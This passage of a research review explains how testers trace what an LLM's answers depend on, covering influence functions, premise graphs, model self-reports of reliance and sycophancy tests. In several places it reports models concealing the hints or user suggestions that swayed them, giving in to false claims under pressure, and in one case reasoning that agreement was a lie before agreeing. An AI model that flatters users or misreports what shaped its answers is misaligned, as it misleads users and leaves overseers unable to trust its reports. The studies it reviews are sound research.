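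For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and answers "Not safe" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Nine of its ten training documents warn against taking a drug with grapefruit juice, and one claims that the combination is safe. The loss is −ln p for each warning and −ln(1 − p) for the other document, and the best fit is p = 0.9. For one of the warnings:

- The gradient of the answer's log probability is 1 − p, or 0.1.
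- The curvature of the average loss is p(1 − p), or 0.09.
- The gradient of the warning's loss is −(1 − p), or −0.1.

The estimated change is 0.1 × (1/0.09) × (−0.1)/10, or about −0.011, which would lower p from 0.900 to 0.890. Retraining on the other nine documents gives 8/9, or 0.889, so the estimate is close. It also correctly shows that no single warning is load-bearing.

### Approximations for large models

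Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The main obstacle for larger models was the curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. One layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, has 2.4 million weights, so the curvature matrix for that layer alone has 5.6 trillion entries. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and one on the gradients at its outputs. For the GPT-2 layer, these have about 10 million entries in total. Researchers also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature so that the matrix can be inverted.

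Calculating a gradient for every document also takes a lot of computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all of a model's training documents for a single question takes about as much computation as training the model did. A tester can compress and store the gradients to reuse them for later questions. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used a compression method of the same name to do this for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

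The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training large models before that. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that influence functions then approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. This is how the model would change if one document counted more or less in the training loss while a penalty kept the model's parameters and predictions close to their current values. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret influence as the trained model's sensitivity to a document, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another justification by proving that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of tracing a document's effect through every step of a long training run, even if the loss has no single minimum.

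The formula uses only the final model, so it can't show when a document appeared in training. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), it therefore also can't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. A warning that appeared early in training and one that appeared in the last week may get the same score.

Some methods disagree because they measure different effects, and they would still disagree if every effect were computed exactly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the effects accurately. Removing an example ranked the training examples differently from giving it extra weight. The rankings also depended on whether the effect was measured on the loss or on the raw score of the chosen class. For the chatbot, scoring the log probability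 of "Not safe" may find documents that make that phrase common. Scoring how much more likely "Not safe" is than "Safe" is closer to the question about the drug.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they do simple maths. They tested two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions, working through the maths in written steps. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each response.

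For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For maths questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents outside the top 500.

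Influential documents for the maths questions often showed how to do the calculation. Twenty questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. Documents that gave the method, as a formula or computer code, were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that looked like the maths questions but needed no reasoning.

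Ruis and colleagues conclude that models rely less on individual documents for reasoning than for facts. To compare responses of different lengths, they divided each document's influence by the amount of information in the response. The resulting values were usually lower for maths questions than for factual ones, and varied less between questions.

With the larger model, the highest-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence on maths questions than on factual ones. As an explanation, the researchers suggest that a model may have to read a fact many times to memorise it, but they acknowledge that the finding may be noise. For the maths question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

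It makes little sense to look for one load-bearing document behind a skill like calculating slopes, because many documents contain the same formula. An obscure fact, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, is a better candidate for this kind of search. But a high rank shows only that a document mattered more than others in the sample. The sample covered part of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, so it may not have included the most important document. Finding the right answer in an influential document also doesn't show that the model learned it there, especially as the models got half of the factual questions wrong.

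### Documents that matter together

A widely repeated fact is overdetermined, so testers need to know the effect of removing a whole group of documents. They usually estimate this by adding up the individual scores. In the one-weight example, the scores for eight of the nine warnings add up to about −0.089, which predicts that p will fall from 0.90 to 0.82. But removing those eight leaves one warning and one document claiming the drug is safe, so retraining gives p = 0.50. The estimate is wrong because each warning matters more as the others are removed, while the individual scores measure its effect only when all nine are present.

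Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a similar result for linear regression. If the data contain c identical copies of an example, removing all of them changes the prediction by

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. Here h is the example's leverage, a measure of how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example itself. With a leverage of 0.1 and nine copies, the effect is 81 times as large, not nine times. The opposite can also happen. Two examples may each raise a prediction when removed alone, yet removing both may raise it less than removing just one of them.

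The most influential subset problem is to find the group of at most k documents whose removal would change an answer most. Researchers often take the k documents with the highest individual scores, but Hu and colleagues show that this can fail even when the scores are exact. In their experiments with regression, classification and a small neural network, they found more influential groups by removing the top document, refitting the model, recalculating the scores and repeating.

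However, this method can't undo a bad first choice. If some other document has a larger individual effect than any one copy of the warning, the method removes that document first and may never find the cluster of warnings. It also requires retraining the model after every removal, which influence functions were used to avoid.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a term for each pair of documents. The term comes from a more accurate approximation of how the answer's score responds to a change in the weights. In the one-weight example, it lowers the prediction only from 0.82 to 0.79, when the true value is 0.50, because most of the error comes from underestimating how far the weight moves.

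The pair terms helped more in the researchers' own tests, which compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of small models and datasets. The researchers deliberately chose groups of similar examples. The rank correlation between summed scores and the true effects ranged from strong to near zero, and adding the pair terms raised it in every test, by up to 0.67.

The researchers also used the scores to choose about 13,500 fine-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B from a pool of 270,000. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 for a choice that took interactions between examples into account. The highest-scoring examples probably did worse than random ones because they tend to resemble one another, so the model learns less from them together than you would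 expect from their individual scores.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers usually validate influence estimates with the linear datamodeling score. The version described in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data. The tester adds up the influence scores of the documents in each model's half and checks whether the sums rank the models in the same order as their actual losses on a test passage. Hu and colleagues object that this favours methods that assume effects add up. The score is also of little use for testing repeated facts, because if a warning appears in nine documents, a random half of the data will leave out all nine only about once in 500 times.

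Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on a small training set of 1,024 passages. They chose 50 passages at random and trained GPT-2 small without each one in turn. They repeated the experiment 50 times to average out the randomness of training, for a total of 2,550 runs. LoRIF's predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the actual effects, compared with 0.36 for an older method. The estimates are clearly better than chance, but a tester could easily pick the wrong document as the most important.

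Removing larger groups gave clearer results. Li and colleagues used a full training set of 232,585 passages and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On average over ten test passages, removing the 1 per cent of training data with the highest scores for a passage raised its perplexity by 2.9. Removing the 1 per cent with the lowest scores reduced it by 0.7, even though the model had less data to train on. Removing only the 128 highest-scoring training passages raised it by 0.9.

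The researchers also found that relevant documents aren't necessarily influential. For OLMo-3-7B, a search by similarity of meaning found examples that a language model judged more relevant to the question than those found by the older influence method. But when they trained OLMo for one more step on the examples, the ones found by similarity raised the probability of the response much less, scoring 0.14 against 0.55 for the influence method.

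LoRIF and the older method ranked the same fine-tuning example first for many questions on sensitive subjects, including verbal abuse and legal negligence. In that example, the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes the discriminatory monologue the user asked for. The researchers suggest that OLMo learned this pattern of disclaiming and complying, but they didn't retrain the model without the example to test this.

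Dai and colleagues retrained models without the documents their method had identified. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5 per cent of the training data) and trained again. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models tested, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points.

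For five of the phenomena, there were enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of those instead, and this did less damage. Searching the training data for obvious examples of the construction would therefore have missed more important sentences. But tens of thousands of sentences were removed at a time, so the result doesn't show that any one of them mattered.

Influence functions did worse on facts than on grammar. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the names was uncommon, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. For the facts that only the model with the full data had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. At most 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned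 both names, compared with up to 86 per cent that showed the right construction in a parallel test on grammar.

With the method the researchers found most consistent overall, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a step in the calculation that gives each word in a short text more weight. Other sentences with one name may have influenced the model's answers, because a model that often reads "Paris" is more likely to give it as an answer. Retraining without the highest-ranked sentences would have helped settle this, but the researchers removed only sentences they had selected by name.

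The retraining also showed that facts are hard to remove. Of the facts with enough coverage in Wikipedia, the full model got 20.5 per cent right, and the model trained without the relevant sentences got only 3.2 percentage points fewer. The second model failed on 261 facts that the first had got right, so the small net drop implies that it also got about 160 right that the first had got wrong. The researchers explain some of these gains by the loss of competing answers. For example, a model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since each model was trained only once.

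In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose a way to retrain with less compute. They start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, replace the relevant documents in the next batch of data and repeat only that part of the training. This can show what the batch contributed, but not what the model had already learned from earlier copies of the same fact. They found that documents chosen because they mention both names, or because a search engine matches them to the question, don't fully account for what models know. A tester could check a shortlist based on influence scores in the same way, by replacing all the documents on it at once and then each one separately.

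## Judging dependence from text and asking the model

Reading the reasoning to judge which steps depend on which, or asking the model what it relied on, takes far less computation than most of the methods so far. Researchers have checked both shortcuts against measured effects. Reading the text can show what the argument needs, but this isn't always what the model used. Most current models give unreliable reports of what influenced their answers, although training can make these reports more reliable.

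### Linking each step to its premises

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models link each step of a mathematical solution to the earlier steps it needs. They call the resulting graph a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. A step's premises are a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. That set need not be minimal or sufficient for getting the model to write the step.

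Suppose a solution has three steps: three boxes of 12 eggs make 38 eggs, Ana breaks two, and 36 eggs are left. The third step has the first two as its premises. Its subtraction is correct, but its result is wrong because the total in the first step should be 36. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error.

The test used solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written to problems from four maths datasets. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the reference premises, and two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found discrepancies in 4. Llama 3.1 70B identified 96 to 98 per cent of the reference premises, depending on the dataset, while GPT-4o identified 90 to 94 per cent and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B identified 60 to 73 per cent.

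Precision was lower, with 14 to 31 per cent of the premises GPT-4o proposed missing from the reference set. Mukherjee and colleagues consider this less important, because an unnecessary premise doesn't stop anyone from checking a step. It matters more to someone looking for a load-bearing premise, since each false link makes a step look necessary when it isn't. Asking about one pair of steps at a time made the problem worse. On correct solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o's precision fell from 89 to 75 per cent, and the researchers report that this approach often linked steps to the premises of their premises.

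To find errors, a model checks each step's arithmetic by itself and its logic against its premises alone. The program then follows the links and marks any valid step that rests on a wrong one as an accumulation error. The paper reports that accuracy rose by 6 to 16 percentage points compared with having the model read the whole solution so far. Its detailed results vary more, from a loss of 5 points for the smallest Llama model on one dataset to a gain of 17 for Qwen 2.5 72B on another. Accumulation errors showed the largest improvement. In incorrect GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o recognised 13 per cent of these errors when it read the whole solution so far and 45 per cent with the links.

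The models also flagged more errors in correct solutions. GPT-4o's accuracy on these fell from 99 to 92 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 92 to 65 per cent on GSM8K.

### What the argument needs and what the model used

A premise graph describes the written argument. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses similar graphs to diagnose mistakes and treats the graphs as "an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process". Suppose the chatbot quotes the drug label's warning and concludes that the combination is not safe. The graph links the conclusion to the warning whether or not the model could have reached that conclusion from its training alone.

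A model can also depend on a step that the argument doesn't need. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, give the example of a problem in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning restates the problem, adds "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and later states that each sprint is 60 metres. A premise graph would link the statement about distance to the restated problem. But the model still wrote that statement when the researchers deleted the restatement, presumably because the distance was also in the question. When they deleted the "Hmm" remark, the model wrote something else.

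The researchers turned 50 cases like this into multiple-choice questions for 80 people with university degrees. Each question offered four earlier steps, only one of which would change a later step if deleted. Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, and guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The most popular choice was right for 40 per cent of questions. Spending longer on a question didn't help. Participants scored 21 per cent on questions about Qwen3-32B's reasoning, which is below chance, so their intuitions may have misled them.

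This experiment measured changes to the next sentence, not to the answer. The models had solved all the problems correctly, and the problems were easy enough that deleting a remark would probably not have changed the answer. In the sprint example, the model began planning instead of repeating the distance. The experiment therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how an edit will change what a model writes next. They might be better at finding the fact an answer depends on.

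Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, made more detailed graphs for 1,260 traces from five models. The links distinguish between inferring a result and checking one, for example. In the traces from reasoning models, 79.6 per cent of the erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, 14.4 per cent led to a wrong answer and 6.0 per cent led to a correct one. A reader who finds a mistake in a long trace therefore shouldn't assume that the answer depends on it. But a mistake with no path to the answer may still have affected it. A failed attempt can lead a model to try the method that works, even if the final argument uses nothing from the attempt.

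Lee and colleagues also compared their links with the attention-suppression scores introduced by Bogdan and colleagues. For one model's solutions to competition maths problems, the scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones just before it. Lee and colleagues conclude that causal dependence between steps doesn't match the structure of the text. Some of the mismatch may come from the scores, which agreed only weakly with resampling in Bogdan and colleagues' tests.

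Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, combine the two kinds of dependence. They start with how much the earlier steps reveal about what the model writes next, and divide it into two parts:

I(step; all earlier steps) = I(step; its premises) + I(step; other earlier steps, given its premises).

Here I is mutual information, and every term is conditioned on the question. The second part is dependence that the written argument doesn't explain, such as the effect of "let me break this down". When this part was larger for the final answer, the model tended to be less certain, but the answer wasn't consistently more likely to be wrong.

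The division depends on which premises the graph contains, and this method keeps only one minimal set for each step. If the label and the leaflet would each support "not safe" and the graph keeps the label, any further dependence on the leaflet counts as unexplained, even though the leaflet is an equally good premise.

### Picking out the steps that mattered

A tester can ask a language model to judge which steps affected the answer, as an alternative to mapping the argument. Du and colleagues compared such judgements with the step advantages they had measured from rollouts. They used four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge received a maths question, the correct answer, another model's full response and one step from that response, and estimated how much the step had changed the probability of the response's final answer.

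Only 1.8 per cent of the steps in the main test were consequential, so a judge could be right about 98 per cent of the time by calling every step inconsequential. The researchers therefore used PR-AUC, which summarises a judge's precision as it finds more of the consequential steps. Guessing scores about 0.018, the share of steps that are consequential. Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half.

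The smallest judge scored 0.021 and the best scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On problems from a separate competition, the best judge reached about a sixth of the ceiling. Another version took the difference between the judge's estimates of the answer's probability before and after each step. This did no better than guessing, whatever the size of the judge.

Du and colleagues then trained the same four models on measured examples. The trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in a correct answer. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps that a critic rated most important, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential when the answer was wrong, which is close to the ceiling, compared with only 8 to 16 per cent when it was correct.

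The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to recognise than the insights that lead to a correct answer. They also point out that a critic could score well on wrong responses by flagging the line that states the final answer. That line is often the consequential step, because the model makes up an answer at the end, but it isn't a premise. The critics also saw the correct answer, which may have helped them find the error in a wrong response.

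The critics' advantage on wrong answers depends on what they have to predict. When they had to predict each step's effect on the chance of a correct answer, they scored lower overall and, relative to guessing, did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones.

More capable judges may do better, since the untrained ones improved with size, though the trained critics hardly did. There is also a limit to what any judge can learn from the text, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the text doesn't show. A judge would have to know the model as well as its reasoning.

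### Asking the model what it relied on

Another approach is to ask the model itself. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, had models end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". They then checked these lines by removing the information.

Suppose a user asks a trivia question and adds, "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The researchers record the model's answer, then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. Let c be the number of those four answers that are X.

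- The suggestion is influential if the original answer was X and c is 0 or 1.
- It is non-influential if the original answer was not X, or if c is 3 or 4.
- The case is unscored if the original answer was X and c is 2.

Four answers are enough when the model has a clear preference. If it would say X half the time anyway, a matching answer has a 31 per cent chance of being labelled influential, a 31 per cent chance of being labelled non-influential, and a 38 per cent chance of going unscored. Such cases seem to have been uncommon. When the researchers simulated drawing the four answers again, 97 to 98 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

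This but-for test counts a piece of information as influential only if removing it would change the answer, so if the label and the leaflet both warn against grapefruit juice, neither counts as influential. An accurate report would then be "none", even for a model that knew nothing about the drug. A reader would probably take "none" to mean that the model answered from its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several pieces of information, but only where the pieces supported conflicting answers.

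The reports are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits influential information and how often it doesn't credit non-influential information. A model scores 0.5 if it always credits the user or never does. Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, with each question asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows six of these models, along with Qwen3-8B before and after a training method called CREDIT.

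| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

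Nine of the eleven frontier models credited the user in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases where the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. The models rarely mentioned this influence elsewhere in their responses.

Frontier models didn't often adopt wrong suggestions. Depending on the model, 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of wrong suggestions were influential on trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 per cent on questions about common misconceptions, so most of the influential cases come from the misconception questions.

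Models may also be better at disclosing some sources than others. When the developer's instructions contained an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it in 92 per cent of 40 cases where the key influenced its answer, and never when it didn't. It credited user suggestions in only 8 per cent of the cases where they influenced its answer.

### Agreeing with a suggestion and depending on it

A user can already see whether the answer matches their suggestion. The model's report is useful only if it shows whether the model would have given that answer anyway, because the match provides some confirmation only when the model reached the answer independently.

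In another set of 500 questions, untrained Qwen3-8B gave 427 correct answers that agreed with a correct suggestion. This count excludes questions on which its unaided answers were mixed. Only 93 of those answers depended on the suggestion, and the model could answer the other 334 questions correctly without it.

A rule that credits the user's suggestion whenever the model's answer matches it has a surprisingly high balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models rarely repeat a user's wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. When the suggestion was correct, the rule scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen3 models. A fair test of self-report therefore has to look separately at answers that match the suggestion.

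### Training models to report dependence

Zhou and colleagues developed CREDIT (Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training) to teach models this distinction. It has four steps:

1. The model answers questions that come with extra information and states what it relied on.
2. The researchers remove the information and collect four more answers to find out whether it was influential.
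3. They correct the statement where necessary, but keep the model's reasoning and answer.
4. They train the model further on the edited responses.

The extra information was a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. Training Qwen3-8B on about 27,500 examples raised its balanced accuracy on user suggestions in the main test from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, it credited none of the influential suggestions. Afterwards, it credited 86 per cent of them and 14 per cent of the non-influential ones. For answers that agreed with the suggestion, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90 overall.

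Training on the same statements in shuffled order left the score at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer gave a score of 0.51.

Training the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning also failed to improve its final statements. The researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. The model learned to write such sentences with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final statements stayed at 0.50. This may have been because the training examples still ended with the model's original statements, most of which said "none" even when the suggestion was influential, but leaving those statements out of the training gave the same result. A user who sees only the answer would therefore not learn about the influence, although someone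 monitoring the reasoning would.

CREDIT can create the opposite mismatch. The model often drafts its statement while reasoning. After training, the final version contradicted the draft in 26 per cent of these cases, up from 2 per cent before. In one example, hidden data in the prompt falsely named Fidel Castro as the leader assassinated by Ramón Mercader, who killed Leon Trotsky. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was using this data, but then answered "Fidel Castro" and reported that it had relied on nothing.

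Accurate reports don't necessarily mean that a model can observe its own processing. For answers that agreed with the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model with an AUROC of 0.78. The model may similarly have learned which questions it tends to get wrong. Adding the model's statement raised the classifier's AUROC to 0.87, so the statement contains some additional information. Zhou and colleagues claim only that CREDIT makes reports more accurate, not that it gives models introspection.

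### Where the training stops working

The trained Qwen3-8B still made errors in about one in six responses across the different types of information. In a sample of 50 cases where it wrongly credited information, 48 involved information that agreed with the answer it would have given anyway. In 32 of 50 cases where it failed to credit information it had used, it presented the answer as its own knowledge. Both kinds of error were more common when its answers without the information varied, which is when a user would most need an accurate report.

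The training partly carried over to new types of information. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts. With different wording, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. For notes in the developer's instructions, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. When such a note stated the answer, the model almost always followed it, but credited it in only 2 per cent of the cases where the note influenced the model's answer.

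Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other sources worse. The score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Prompts with two conflicting sources were still difficult after the full training, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.64 to 0.75. When another AI's answer was the influential source, the model credited it less than a tenth of the time. All these tests used questions with short answers, and the largest model trained had 14 billion parameters.

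Running the model again is more reliable. One extra answer generated without the suggestion reproduced the influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat too high, because the extra answer was one of the four used to make the labels, but it is well above CREDIT's 0.86. Self-report is still useful when re-running isn't practical, because each additional source needs its own set of runs, and some sources, such as a tool's output in the middle of a long task, are hard to remove without changing the task.

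## Whether dependency tests catch sycophancy

A user's opinion is usually an easy premise to test, because a tester can delete it and ask the question again. Suppose the patient adds "I think it's fine with grapefruit juice" and the chatbot answers "safe". If the chatbot answers "not safe" without that remark, the remark was load-bearing. The first answer was also sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed with the user instead of giving the answer it would otherwise have given. But the test can fail when a user presses a point over a long conversation, and it finds nothing when the opinion matches what the model would have said anyway.

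### Deleting the opinion

The comparison needs several rollouts with the opinion and several without it. The model has to write its reasoning from scratch each time, because reasoning it wrote after reading the opinion may still be influenced by it.

The tester also has to delete only the opinion. If the patient wrote "my pharmacist says the new label has no warning", deleting the sentence removes evidence too, and a model that changes its answer because of evidence may be right to do so. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for counting any changed answer as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Deleting the opinion can show that it changed the answer, but not whether the claim called for any of those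 responses.

Researchers have used this comparison for years to test whether models disclose what influenced them. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) reordered the options in example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. This swayed the models' answers to new questions, but the models often misrepresented why in their written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic inserted hints such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]". According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it seemed to have relied on it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Frontier models now rarely adopt a user's wrong suggestion on trivia questions, but Zhou and colleagues found that most still seldom disclose it when they do.

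### Opinions that match the answer

Suppose the patient writes "I don't think it's safe", and the chatbot would have answered "not safe" 94 per cent of the time without the remark. Deleting the remark barely changes the answers, which correctly shows that it wasn't load-bearing. But the test doesn't show whether the chatbot would have agreed just as readily if the patient had said it was safe.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, therefore reverse the opinion instead of deleting it. They choose one answer as the reference and calculate

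S = log₁₀[ (P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ) ],

where P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model gives the reference answer when the user favours it, P₋ is the share when the user opposes it, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive score means that the model tends to follow the user, and a negative score means that it tends to do the opposite. The test needs no correct answer, so it also works for moral and political questions.

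The scores are hard to compare because they depend on which answer is the reference. Suppose the chatbot answers "not safe" 96 per cent of the time when the patient favours that answer and 60 per cent when the patient opposes it. With "not safe" as the reference, S is log₁₀(0.96/0.60), or 0.20. With "safe" as the reference, the same behaviour gives log₁₀(0.40/0.04), or 1. The difference between the two rates is 36 percentage points with either reference.

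Very high scores mostly reflect the constant τ. Bhalla and Gligorić report a score of 5.97 for Mistral Large 3 when it had to choose the better of two responses. With 500 prompts, the smallest P₋ above zero is 0.002, which would limit S to 2.7. P₋ must therefore have been zero, and with τ set to 10⁻⁶, P₊ must have been about 93 per cent. A larger τ would have given a much lower score for the same answers.

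The direction of the results is more informative. On questions about personal conflicts, all six models leaned towards the user's view at every level of certainty. The effect generally grew as the user expressed more certainty. It was strongest and most consistent for imperatives, although obeying an imperative may be instruction-following rather than sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate questions, where it tended to oppose views that users expressed with certainty, so its answers still depended on the user's opinion but weren't sycophantic.

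Reversing the user's opinion tests how susceptible the model is to it, but not whether a particular answer depended on the original opinion. In the patient example, the model would usually have answered "not safe" without any remark, so the remark wasn't load-bearing, even if the opposite remark would have changed the answer. To test both, a tester should run the prompt with the original opinion, with the opposite one and with none.

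### Pressure spread over a conversation

A user who disagrees repeatedly provides many messages to test. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user in conversations of up to 25 turns. The user first asked an ordinary question that contained a false assumption or a stereotype, then challenged each reply with a new argument until the tested model asserted the false claim in its own voice or the turns ran out. The table shows how often the models gave in.

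| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The rates for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which the model never stated the correct position, so not all of these failures are sycophancy.

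The increase doesn't show that pressure builds up, because each new message gives the model another chance to give in. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in 25 per cent of the time within 5 turns and 65 per cent within 25 turns. If it had been equally likely to give in after every message, the second figure would have been more than 75 per cent. The models may hold some facts more firmly than others, so that they give in early on the weakly held ones and keep their answers on the rest.

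A keep-only test can show whether the last message would have been enough by itself. Deleting one message from the middle is harder to interpret, because the model's reply to it stays in the conversation and later messages respond to that reply. A better test would cut the conversation at that message and regenerate the rest.

Longer conversations don't always make models more sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, and found that the average rate of sycophancy in Grok 4.2's reasoning was 37 per cent under single-turn pressure but 11 per cent over several turns. Appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in single-turn tests, and the reverse was true over several turns. A test with one kind of message can therefore poorly predict a model's behaviour in another setting.

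Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in to the user. For the models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of those turns. In one conversation, a user kept claiming that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed at turn 12, although its reasoning identified agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note that the reply left out. A user who saw only the reply would not have noticed this.

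### Profiles and memories

Sometimes there is no stated opinion to delete. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They gave models these histories, or short profiles based on them, before asking for advice about personal conflicts. A reply counted as agreement if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong. Profiles increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Even invented conversations unrelated to the user increased agreement by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

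Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement with 3,298 invented messages. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points and a range of 0.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect, so the increase probably came from the match between the profile and the message.

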